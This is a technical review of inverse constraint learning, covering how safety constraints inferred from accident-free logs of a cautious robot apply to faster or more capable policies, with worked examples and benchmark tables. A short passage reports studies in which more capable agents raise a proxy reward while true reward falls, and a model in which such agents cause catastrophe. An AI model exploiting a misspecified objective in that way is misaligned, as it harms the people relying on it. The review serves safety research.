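# Extending safety constraints learned from cautious behavior to more capable policies

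## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A machine that has run cautiously for a long time leaves a record of behavior that did no harm. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and reliability engineering use such records to work out safety constraints, meaning conditions that the machine must not violate. They would like to apply the same constraints to a successor that is faster, more skilled or less cautious, but the record covers only the old machine's behavior.

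Suppose a delivery robot has carried parcels along an office corridor for a year at up to 1 meter per second, a slow walk, without a collision. Its owner now wants to run it at 3 meters per second, a jogger's pace. What does the year of data prove about the robot's safety at the higher speed?

### What a clean year proves

Suppose the robot made 10,000 trips, each with the same independent chance p of a collision. The chance of a year without a collision is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p rises above roughly 3 in 10,000. After such a year, the owner can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the slow robot hits something on fewer than one trip in 3,300. In general, n trips without an accident give a bound of about 3/n, so showing that an accident is rarer takes proportionally more trips. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo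 and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that it would take 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at the same confidence, that a type of self-driving car kills no more people per mile than the average American driver.

The claim also covers only the slow robot. The calculation treats last year's trips and next year's trips as draws from a single process. According to Bishop and colleagues, that is certain only if the vehicle and the way it is used stay the same, and the old trips must have the same mix of conditions as the new ones. They list velocity among those conditions. The owner has no trips at 3 m/s, so n = 0 and 3/n gives no bound. The owner did learn some things during the year that don't depend on speed, such as that the map is accurate and that the sensors detect the glass door at the far end, though how much credit those facts deserve is a separate question.

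Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) observe in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors in industry tend to give such evidence full credit or none. They calculate partial credit for an autonomous car that has driven without failure in winter and now faces summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident that the chance of failure per driving scenario is below 1 in 10,000 in each season. On those assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones. The evidence loses most of its weight even in this favorable case, where the car is the same and the weather is milder. The robot's owner faces an unfavorable case, because the robot's own behavior changes, and in a direction that most people would expect to be more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes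 in the system's own behavior to future work.

Something close to the robot's situation happened to the Ariane 5 rocket. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion, ran practically the same software as Ariane 4's. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the maiden flight to one unprotected step in that software, which converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format with a maximum of 32,767. The number could not get that high on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the conversion failed in the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, in the active one, causing the rocket to veer off course and break up. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The engineers had kept it for commonality,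 and the Board presumed this was because changing software that had worked well seemed unwise. Nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's own trajectory, and *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, says the tests "were not sufficiently representative."

Ariane 4's flights always stayed well below a velocity limit, so their clean record gave no evidence that the limit existed.

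### The terms, applied to the corridor

A *state* is the robot's position, speed and surroundings at one moment. An *action* is a command to its motors. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that chooses an action in each state. The *reference policy* is the cautious rule that drove the robot for the past year. It produced the data, and the owner accepts its risk. The *candidate policy* is the rule that would drive at up to 3 m/s.

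*Reward* measures what the owner wants more of, here parcels per hour. A *constraint* is a condition on states or actions that the robot must not violate, here that it touches no person, wall or door. The two need separate treatment because the reward can be blind to the constraint. Clipping someone's heel costs the robot no delivery time. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, write the owner's problem in a standard form:

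maximize E[r(X, A)] subject to E[ℓ(X, A)] ≤ α

Here X is the situation, A the action the policy picks, r the reward, ℓ a loss that measures violation of the constraint, and E the average over situations and actions. The number α is the *risk tolerance*, the largest expected loss the owner will accept. If one decision covers one trip, and ℓ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, then α = 0.0003 means accepting an average of three collisions in 10,000 trips. This is about the upper limit that the clean year can establish for the slow robot's collision rate. Setting α to zero turns the constraint into an absolute prohibition.

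*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sets of states that are easy to confuse. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as when the robot is touching the door. The *safe set* contains the states from which the robot can still stay out of the failure set indefinitely, even against the worst disturbance its designers allow for.

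Braking shows the difference. A robot that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop from speed *v*. With *a* = 1 m/s², it needs 0.5 meters from 1 m/s and 4.5 meters from 3 m/s. If the robot is heading straight for a closed door 2 meters away, in a corridor too narrow to swerve, it is in the safe set at 1 m/s. At 3 m/s it is still outside the failure set because it hasn't touched anything, but no command can prevent the crash. Control engineers call the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure set itself, the *backward reachable tube*.

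The last term is the *support* of a policy, the set of states and actions to which it gives more than zero probability. Many statistical methods for reusing old logs require "full support", meaning that the policy that produced the logs gives every action a non-zero probability in every context (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020, *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*). The reference policy never commanded more than 1 m/s, so the higher speeds the owner wants all lie outside its support. At those speeds, the likelihood ratio, which is the candidate's probability of an action divided by the reference policy's, has a zero in the denominator.

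### What a missing state can mean

Suppose the log contains no visits to the top step of the stairwell beside the elevator, no visits to an alcove where nobody receives parcels, and no travel at 3 m/s down the middle of the empty corridor at night. The stairwell is dangerous. The alcove is harmless, but a trip there earns nothing. High speed in the empty corridor may be safe, but nobody tried it because the motor had a cap. The log doesn't distinguish these cases, since all three are simply missing from it. A person can tell them apart by knowing about stairs, parcels and motor caps, but the log doesn't contain that knowledge.

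*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two constraints differ only on states the demonstrator never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives a small example with a grid of 25 cells. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵ possible constraints, about 34 million. Four safe demonstrations cross 17 of the cells and so prove those 17 safe. Each of the other eight could still be safe or unsafe, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 constraints that all fit the data perfectly.

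Repeating the same cautious behavior does not help. A second year at 1 m/s would halve only the bound on the slow robot's collision rate, and a hundred more runs over the same 17 cells would still leave 256 possible constraints. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes the same problem for neural networks. When every demonstration obeys the constraint, the network gets little direct information about violations away from the demonstrated paths.

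### Permitting harm and forbidding the harmless

A learned constraint can permit something harmful or forbid something harmless. Neither mistake can be detected from an accident-free log. Because the log contains no violations, it is consistent with a constraint that permits everything, and it is also consistent with one that forbids every unvisited state.

Learning algorithms can infer constraints that are too restrictive. Kim and colleagues explain why this happens in methods that compare the demonstrator with a learner that explores more widely. The training objective favors penalizing whatever the learner does and the demonstrator does not, so it favors forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do, including safe behavior. For the robot, that means a rule against the stairwell, the alcove and any speed above 1 m/s.

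*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) uses a single threshold to set the trade-off between the two errors. The method treats every demonstrated state as safe. An exploring policy supplies further states that are not known to be safe or forbidden, and the algorithm marks one as forbidden if its average distance from the nearest demonstrated states exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the constraint stricter, and at zero nearly every state that the demonstrations did not visit becomes forbidden. Peng and Billard concede that the threshold can be tricky to choose, and describe it as the user's belief about how large the forbidden region is. If the owner measures distance in speed alone, a threshold of 0.5 m/s rules out the candidate policy and one of 2.5 m/s allows it,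 and the log contains no evidence that favors either value.

Distance is also a poor measure of danger. The top step may be 30 centimeters from the robot's daily route, and the harmless alcove 10 meters from it. Any limit between those two distances would treat the step as safe and the alcove as dangerous.

If the constraint is too strict, deliveries stay slow and the owner notices within a week. If it is too lax, the owner sees no problem until the robot enters a state that the constraint should have ruled out. Whether the robot ever enters such a state depends on its policy, including how capable that policy is.

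### Ways of being more capable

"More capable" covers several changes, and they put different strains on an old constraint.

A robot has better control if it reacts sooner, brakes harder, steers more finely or sees further. It can then avoid failure in situations where the old robot could not, so the safe set grows. A rule learned from the old robot, such as "at full speed, stay half a meter from closed doors", becomes stricter than necessary.

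A robot with more speed or reach enters states that the log lacks. The half-meter rule was just sufficient at 1 m/s, but it does not prevent a crash when the robot is fast enough to need four and a half meters to stop.

New kinds of action can cause failures that the old constraint has no condition for. If the robot is given an arm that opens doors, it can push a door into someone standing behind it, and no amount of driving data from a robot without an arm covers that failure.

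Stronger optimization does not require new hardware. For example, a learned constraint might wrongly permit a robot to drive on a strip of floor along the wall, where office doors swing outward. The old policy drove down the middle and never used the strip, so the error had no effect. A better route planner finds that staying close to the wall on the bend saves half a second, so it sends the robot through the strip on every trip, and the same error now puts the robot in the path of opening doors.

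*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studies this last kind of change in learning agents that pursue a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants. As the models grew larger, proxy reward went up and true reward went down. The paper also varies the number of training steps, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations, and treats all of these as forms of optimization power. For a physical robot, it is useful to distinguish them, because sharper sensors and finer steering can also make the robot safer. In the theoretical model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an extremely large amount of information about the true objective, while an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still improve on the status quo.

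Real upgrades combine these changes. The owner may well fit better brakes along with the faster motor, and then the old constraint can be too strict in one part of the corridor and too lax in another.

### Grounds for going beyond the data

To conclude anything about the candidate policy at 3 m/s, the owner has to add something to the log.

One option is to add an assumption about structure. If the demonstrators always took the most efficient permitted route, any more efficient route they passed up must break some rule. Chou and colleagues reason this way, and Zhang and colleagues combine the same idea with a learned model of how the system moves. Other structural assumptions include smoothness (the risk at 1.1 m/s is close to the risk at 1.0 m/s) and known physics, such as the braking formula.

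The two policies overlap where the reference policy sometimes took the actions that the candidate prefers. There, the owner can estimate the candidate's risk by reweighting the logged outcomes, without a theory of why the demonstrators drove as they did. Prinster and colleagues note that this works provided that the environment is stationary. Where overlap is missing, Sachdeva and colleagues identify three responses: restricting the actions, extrapolating the rewards, or restricting the choice of policies.

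The owner can also collect new data in small steps, with a month at 1.2 m/s, then a month at 1.4. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping", in which a little confidence justifies limited operation, and operation without failures justifies more. Their mathematics covers a growing fleet of unchanged vehicles, whereas each increase in speed changes how the vehicle is used, so the owner still needs some reason to think that operation at 1.2 m/s resembles operation at 1.0.

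## Inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations

The office robot always goes around the landing at the top of the stairs. Cutting across would shorten its usual trip from 60 meters to 54 and let it deliver more parcels per hour. If the people who planned the route wanted short trips and still chose the detour, something probably forbids the shortcut.

Inferring an unstated constraint from a log that contains only safe behavior is called *inverse constraint learning*. The person or policy that supplies the behavior is the *demonstrator* or *expert*, each recorded trip is a *demonstration*, and its sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. The inference relies on an assumption about what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and cautious demonstrators are the most likely to violate that assumption.

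### Shorter paths that nobody took

In 2018, Chou and colleagues worked out the argument for robots when the analyst knows the cost function that the demonstrator minimizes, the equations of motion, the control limits, and the start and goal of each trip. Any trajectory that obeys the equations of motion and control limits, has the same start and goal as the demonstration, and has a lower cost must then break some further constraint.

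The algorithm looks for such trajectories by *hit-and-run sampling*. It starts from one trajectory, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set of cheaper trajectories, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A solver searches for values that meet two conditions:

sum of O(z) over the cells of each demonstration = 0

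sum of O(z) over the cells of each cheaper trajectory ≥ 1

A trajectory that outperforms the demonstration is weak evidence, since the second condition only requires at least one cell along it to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and vary a short piece. If the better-performing version differs in a single cell, that cell must be unsafe. To find which cells are certainly unsafe, the solver marks each cell "safe" in turn and checks whether any constraint still fits the data. If none does, that cell must be unsafe.

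In the 25-cell grid described earlier, adding the shorter trajectories reduces the number of possible constraints from 256 to three. Further demonstrations cannot distinguish these three, which differ in two cells, because no task has a shorter path that crosses only one of the two.

More generally, if the system moves at most a distance Δx per time step, the method can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. Any path that goes deeper also crosses this outer layer, which is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided it. A faster robot could jump over the proven layer between two time steps. This is one of several ways a learned constraint depends on the demonstrator's dynamics. What can be inferred also depends on the cost. When the cost is path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration gives no information about the floor beside it, since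 no path is shorter than a straight line.

### Where the reward pushes against a limit

Sampling higher-reward trajectories is difficult when a robot's motion is complicated. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) instead uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution of a constrained problem has to satisfy. At that solution, any small change that would increase the reward must break a constraint. Each constraint has a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that measures how strongly it blocks such changes, and λ is zero for a constraint whose limit the solution doesn't reach.

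The calculation is short for speed alone. Suppose the reward equals the speed v, and an unknown limit v ≤ θ applies. The conditions are:

1 − λ = 0 and λ(v − θ) = 0

The first gives λ = 1, and the second then forces θ = v. If the robot drives at 1 m/s, the limit must be exactly 1 m/s.

Now suppose the analyst enters the motor's 1 m/s cap as a known constraint with its own multiplier μ. The first condition becomes 1 − λ − μ = 0, which μ = 1 and λ = 0 satisfy. The unknown limit could then be 1 m/s or anything higher, so the log yields a precise speed limit only if the analyst leaves out the cap.

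For a constraint of known form, such as a box with unknown edges, the 2020 method considers every parameter value θ that satisfies the conditions for all the demonstrations. A state is *guaranteed safe* if it satisfies the constraint under all these values and *guaranteed unsafe* if it violates the constraint under all of them. All other states are marked "unsure". The guarantees are correct if each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change improves on it. The true θ then satisfies the conditions, so it is among the values considered. The region marked safe is then an *inner approximation*, which lies entirely inside the real safe region.

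The guarantee depends on knowing the form of the constraint and on having locally optimal demonstrations. Chou and colleagues say the guarantee is difficult to preserve with suboptimal demonstrations, because it is generally unknown how a demonstration's suboptimality relates to its violation of the KKT conditions. They report that the learned sets still tended to be conservative. In one experiment, people in virtual reality gave five imperfect demonstrations of a robot arm serving drinks. From these, the method inferred 15 parameters covering the furniture, the angle of the glass and the distance to keep from the customer.

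They also tested the method with an analyst who is unsure of the demonstrator's cost. With two unknown weights that could be negative, the demonstrator might have wanted the longest path, so the method learned nothing about the constraint. With 20 unknown weights, all positive, it recovered the whole constraint. The number of unknowns mattered less than whether the analyst could rule out motives that would explain the behavior without any constraint.

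Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, show that a linear constraint with a known offset can be recovered exactly from n linearly independent states on its boundary, where n is the dimension of the state. This requires knowing how many constraints there are and which states touch them, and they call these assumptions strong. Without that knowledge, their method adds constraints one at a time, choosing each to bring the demonstrations closer to satisfying the KKT conditions.

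### A policy learner and a constraint learner take turns

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* replaces the equations of motion with trial and error, usually in a simulator. Two learners alternate. In the version by Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, round k consists of two steps:

constraint step: choose C_k to maximize the sum of E[C] over the policies π₁, …, π_k, subject to E[C] = 0 for the expert

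policy step: choose π_{k+1} to maximize E[R], subject to E[C_k] = 0

Here R is the total reward of a trajectory, and C is 1 if the trajectory breaks the proposed rule and 0 if it does not. With no rule in force, the policy learner sends the office robot across the landing at 3 m/s. The constraint learner then searches for a rule that this trip breaks and the expert's trips obey. Either "stay below 2 m/s" or "keep off the landing" would work. If it picks the speed rule, the next policy crosses the landing at 1.9 m/s, and the constraint learner must find a rule that also excludes that trip. This repeats until the policy learner can no longer earn more reward than the expert without breaking the rule.

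Cho and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because many rules can separate the two sets of trips. Their algorithm favors short rules and writes them in temporal logic, which can express conditions on the order of events, such as "wait until the door is open". *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a similar loop as a step toward learning barrier functions, which are used in safety filters.

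One known weakness of the loop is that the policy learner has to try forbidden behavior, which is acceptable in a good simulator but dangerous in a real corridor. Peng and Billard point to another problem in earlier versions, where training pushes every state the learner visits toward "forbidden" and every demonstrated state toward "permitted". As the learner improves, it visits more of the same states as the expert, so training pushes those states in both directions and the constraint may end up forbidding states that the expert safely visited.

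Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, explain why such methods can produce policies that are too cautious or too risky. Some methods judge a whole trajectory by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. A trajectory of 100 steps, each rated 99% safe, then scores only 37%, and a single unfamiliar step can give an otherwise good trajectory a low score, which makes the policy too cautious. But where the estimate for a step is near 50% and the reward is high, the reward can outweigh the doubt and lead the policy into unchecked states. Their own algorithm rates each step separately and discourages the policy from valuing unfamiliar steps above nearby demonstrated ones. However, it trains a policy without recovering an explicit constraint, so the robot's owner would have no rule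 to apply to a candidate policy.

### Imagined trajectories in place of unsafe ones

Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT, needs neither known equations of motion nor unsafe trials. It trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then takes stretches of 24 consecutive steps from the demonstrations, makes 64 variations of each by adding random noise to the actions, and uses the network to predict where the altered actions would have led.

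Each variation's score is the predicted reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come from the final state. The score includes this estimate because a robot that speeds into a dead end collects more reward at first but loses it later. The algorithm treats variations that outscore the expert's own actions as violations. It trains a second network, the learned constraint, to give these variations high values, while a loss based on the KKT conditions keeps the demonstrations on the permitted side.

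A lemma justifies treating a variation that outscores the expert as a violation. It assumes that the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one, and that the scores use the true dynamics and the true value of the best permitted continuation. If a variation outscored the expert and broke no constraint, the robot could follow it and then continue from its last state in the best permitted way. The whole trip would be permitted and would earn more than the expert's, which contradicts the first assumption. So any variation that outscores the expert must break the constraint in at least one step.

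Zhang and colleagues do not expect these assumptions to hold exactly, so they checked the variations against the hidden constraints in five simulated tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the variations that the algorithm kept contained a real violation, even though the dynamics and future rewards were estimates. In a task with a position limit, none of the kept variations violated it at the first step and 83% did at the last, so the stretches have to be long enough for the consequences to appear. The expert data came from policies optimized for the same reward that the algorithm used, so the check supports the learned predictions but does not show what happens with an expert who is slow from habit.

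The researchers also compared learned constraints with the true unsafe regions in four simulated mazes. They measured overlap as the area the two regions share divided by their combined area, so a perfect match scores 1. The new method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for the main baseline, ICSDICE, which also receives data from policies that may have violated the constraint. If the two regions are equal in size, an overlap of 0.707 means that the learned constraint misses about 17% of the unsafe region. The comparison mostly tests shape, because the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15% of each map as unsafe for every method. A planner using the new method's maps spent between 4% and 9% of its time in unsafe areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the planner spent up to 6% of its time there because its controller cut across corners.

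The next tests used simulated walking and running robots with more complicated bodies. The table shows the average number of steps that violated the constraint per 1,000-step run.

| Simulated robot | Hidden constraint | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | summed speed of four joints at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | foot angle within 0.3 of zero | 110.6 | 17.6 |
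| Half-cheetah | position no lower than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The reductions range from 34.6% to 96.8%, so some violations remained in every task. Two of the constraints are speed limits on robots that earn reward for speed, a situation close to the office robot's. One of these robots almost always kept to its limit, while the other exceeded its own in 7% of steps. Some violations may come from the policies rather than the learned constraints, since the researchers trained each policy on a mixed log after removing the transitions that the constraint forbade.

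The learned constraints were stricter than the true ones on all five tasks, admitting a smaller share of the mixed log (20% versus 26% for the walker). The policies still committed violations, so a constraint can be too strict on average and too lax in the regions a policy visits. Training with only the imagined violations produced a constraint that rejected every transition in the mixed log on all five tasks, while training with only the KKT loss produced one that admitted too many on four of the five.

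The problem is easier when the constraint's form is known and only one number in it has to be estimated. For this case, Zhang and colleagues used one demonstration per robot and replaced the constraint network with a solver.

| Simulated robot | Missing number | True value | New method | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | squared radius of obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | squared radius of obstacle | 64 | 64 | not tested |
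| Half-cheetah | lowest permitted position | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | lowest permitted position | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

The new method's estimates were either exact or too strict, because a larger obstacle or a higher position limit forbids more. ICSDICE's estimate was too strict for the half-cheetah and too loose for the ant, where it permitted almost one unit of forbidden ground. The new method's largest error was also for the ant, whose demonstrations fitted the KKT conditions less well.

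### A demonstrator who is slow from habit

Suppose the office robot drives at 1 m/s because an engineer once entered a round number and nobody has revisited it. Counterfactual KKT adds noise to the commands, and some variations reach 1.1 m/s. Because these deliver parcels sooner, they score higher than the demonstration, and the algorithm labels them violations. The KKT calculation gives a limit of exactly 1 m/s, and the alternating loop ends with a similar rule, whether or not 1.1 m/s is dangerous.

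The same thing happens when the demonstrator cares about something that the analyst left out of the reward, such as noise or battery wear. Any sacrifice of reward that the analyst can't explain looks like obedience to a constraint. Small errors in the reward can matter too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with one that a network had learned, the half-cheetah's violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 per run. The KKT conditions use the slope of the reward, and a network can predict the reward's value well while getting its slope wrong. Training the network to match the true slopes reduced violations to 51.1 per run, but an analyst can only do this if the true reward is already known.

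A false speed limit only makes the robot slower, but the owner wants 3 m/s and will be tempted to overrule it. Nothing in the learned constraint indicates that the speed limit comes from habit while the ban on the landing exists because of the stairs.

If the owner knows about the habit, they can fix this by entering 1 m/s as a known constraint, like the motor cap. The algorithm then compares the demonstration only with other trips at up to 1 m/s. The shortcut across the landing would still save six seconds, so the algorithm still infers the ban on the landing. It labels speeds above 1 m/s "unsure", which accurately reflects the log.

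An owner who doesn't know which habits the demonstrator has can instead make a general allowance for inefficiency. Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration of cost c is at most a factor 1 + δ worse than the best permitted one, so they treat a trajectory as unsafe only if its cost is below c/(1 + δ). The office trip takes 60 seconds at 1 m/s and would take 20 seconds at 3 m/s, so δ has to be at least 2 to avoid labeling the faster trip unsafe. The shortcut takes 54 seconds, and the method can label it unsafe only if δ is below about 0.11. No single value of δ therefore allows the higher speed and still prohibits crossing the landing. Chou and colleagues note that the method may learn little when δ is large.

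They also tried a gradual version on recordings of people steering a simulated car. Trajectories that cost less than 90% of the demonstration counted as certainly unsafe, and the assigned probability of being unsafe fell to zero as the cost approached the demonstration's. The resulting map was the least accurate in their experiments, which they had expected because some labels would be wrong.

Peng and Billard build a similar allowance into positive-unlabeled constraint learning. Their algorithm uses a learner's trajectory as evidence of a constraint only if (1 − δ) times its reward is at least the demonstration's reward. If reward is proportional to parcels per hour, a trip at 3 m/s counts as evidence unless δ exceeds 2/3, while the shortcut counts only if δ is at most 0.1. The user sets δ according to confidence in the demonstrator, and also sets the distance threshold discussed earlier.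 The method always treats demonstrated states as safe, so it avoids the conflict that Peng and Billard found in the older loops.

### Asking people to rank trips

Another repair uses judgments about bad behavior. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask a person to sort trajectories into groups, for example good, bad and very bad, and to state roughly how far apart the groups are. The probability that the person prefers trajectory i to trajectory j is modeled as:

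P(i preferred to j) = exp(βRᵢ − m) / [exp(βRᵢ − m) + exp(βRⱼ)]

Rᵢ is the average reward per step, including the unknown penalties for breaking constraints. β measures how consistent the person is, and m is a margin. A larger margin makes the algorithm find penalties that separate the two groups further. In one example, the true penalties for entering two regions are 10 and 100. An ordinary ranking of trips shows that the second region is worse, and the margins are meant to show how much worse.

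This would help the office robot, because a person could rank a fast trip along the empty corridor well above a slow trip over the top step. The good trips no longer have to be optimal. But the method needs examples of bad trips, and an accident-free log has none, so the owner would have to simulate or stage them.

### What safe mixtures can certify

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, obtain a guarantee without assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. They describe each policy by its expected totals of certain *features*, such as the time spent on the landing or the time spent above 1 m/s, with later moments counting for less. They assume that each constraint sets a ceiling on a weighted sum of these totals. If two policies respect the ceiling ξ, then so does any mixture of them:

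J(mixture) = wJ(π₁) + (1 − w)J(π₂) ≤ ξ

J is the expected cost, and w, between 0 and 1, is the first policy's share of the mixture. The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. Every policy whose totals fall inside it is safe, even if the demonstrators were slow or clumsy.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can certify a policy outside the hull as safe from the same data. For any such policy, there are rewards and constraints under which every demonstration is optimal and the policy is unsafe. All the office robot's trips spend zero seconds above 1 m/s, and so does every mixture of them, so the candidate policy is outside the hull if it ever exceeds that speed.

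The guarantee also depends on choosing the right features. If a robot passes a pillar on the left on half its trips and on the right on the others, its average sideways position is the same as that of a robot that drives straight into the pillar. If sideways position is the only feature, the crash falls inside the hull. The theorem doesn't apply in this case, because it requires the cost of hitting the pillar to be a multiple of sideways position, and it isn't. Lindner and colleagues name the need for suitable features as a main limitation, along with the need for safe demonstrations. In small problems with a finite list of states and actions, the time spent on each state-action pair can serve as the features, and the requirement is then always met.

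The hull limits totals, not routes, so it can permit some behavior that nobody demonstrated. In a simulated four-way intersection, the researchers learned constraints from cars turning left and right and used them to train a car to go straight. In another test, they learned constraints among defensive drivers and then used them among aggressive ones. The learned policies stayed safe in both tests, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. Sometimes the optimizer found no policy inside the hull, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection.

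The comparison methods in these tests used inverse reinforcement learning, which represents the demonstrator's restraint as a penalty in the reward. The resulting cars usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and failed to keep safe distances when these constraints conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the task changed, probably because the penalty was the wrong size for the new reward. An owner who gives a candidate policy a stronger incentive for speed should expect the same problem, since a fixed penalty has less effect when the reward for speeding is larger.

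### More tasks, and better chosen ones

Demonstrations of different tasks enlarge the hull and correct some false constraints. If a log contains no visits to the alcove, a learner may forbid it, but one demonstrated delivery there shows that visits are allowed. For this reason, the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues looks for a single constraint that fits the demonstrations of all the tasks. Such a constraint can't forbid places that the demonstrator skipped in one task but visited in another.

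Varying the tasks does not help distinguish a habit from a constraint if the demonstrator keeps the habit in every task. Even if the robot delivers to every room at 1 m/s, 1.1 m/s will still look forbidden. The owner needs a task in which the habit makes the result worse, such as an urgent delivery of medicine. If the demonstrator then drives at 1.5 m/s without an accident, that trip shows that the constraint permits 1.5 m/s in the states it passed through. If the demonstrator stays at 1 m/s and arrives late, a real speed limit becomes more plausible.

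*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates the choice of which demonstrations to request. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the constraint and generating new demonstrations that should improve the estimate. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to its estimate at every point. This would help with speed only if the demonstrator can respond to urgency. The reference policy can't, because it drives at 1 m/s whatever the parcel contains, so the owner would have to ask a person to drive the robot by remote control.

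## Checking whether the constraint fits an agent with different abilities

Suppose the algorithm has inferred from good demonstrations that the robot must slow down well before closed doors, and a mechanic then fits stronger brakes. The learned rule holds for any robot if it describes where the doors are, but it is now out of date if it describes where the robot could no longer stop in time with its old brakes.

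### What inverse constraint learning recovers

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the demonstrator's backward reachable tube, not the failure set.

Their argument starts with a lemma about two experts with the same abilities and the same goal. One must never enter the failure set F, for example by touching a door. The other must never enter the tube, BRT(F), and so must also avoid every state from which touching a door is inevitable. According to the lemma, both have the same best policies:

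best policies that avoid F = best policies that avoid BRT(F)

A policy that never touches a door can't enter the tube, because it would then eventually touch one. A policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which is part of the tube. The two rules therefore permit the same policies, so we can't tell from safe demonstrations which rule the expert had in mind. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) contains an earlier form of this observation, namely that keeping a system out of the tube changes neither its feasible solutions nor its optimal trajectory.

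The theorem concerns a single round of the alternating loop between a policy learner and a constraint learner. The policy learner starts with no constraint. It maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state with some probability. The expert maximizes the same sum but obeys the true constraint, so by the lemma it never enters the tube. Because of the bonus, it visits every state outside the tube. The constraint learner then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of visited states apart. The best possible classifier gives state s the score

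c(s) = log[ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)]

where ρ measures how often a policy visits s. Inside the tube the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite, so the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state, which Qadri and colleagues call difficult to guarantee in practice. Several tasks cover more states than one, and the proof still holds if ρ_expert is the sum over all tasks. But the office robot never exceeds 1 m/s on any task, so even with a perfect classifier, the owner's learned constraint would contain the tube plus every safe state the robot never visited, including those at higher speeds.

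### Two cars and one obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that has to get around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car rolls forward at a nominal speed of 0.6, and a disturbance such as wind can push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile version can raise or lower its forward speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the less agile version, both limits are 0.7.

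The two tubes differ because the cars can back away from the obstacle at different speeds. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can back away at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal gust of about 0.85. The less agile car can back away at only 0.1, so the wind can push it into the obstacle from some distance.

Qadri and colleagues trained expert policies with access to the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. They ran the constraint learner separately on each car's data and computed the true tubes with a numerical solver, using the obstacle's location and the equations of motion. The learned regions resembled the true tubes, with the agile car's region close to the obstacle itself and the less agile car's larger. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations covered thinly.

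This is one simple system with a three-dimensional state. The car sets its speed directly and so has no momentum, which means its tube comes from the wind. A heavy robot has a tube even in still air because it needs room to stop.

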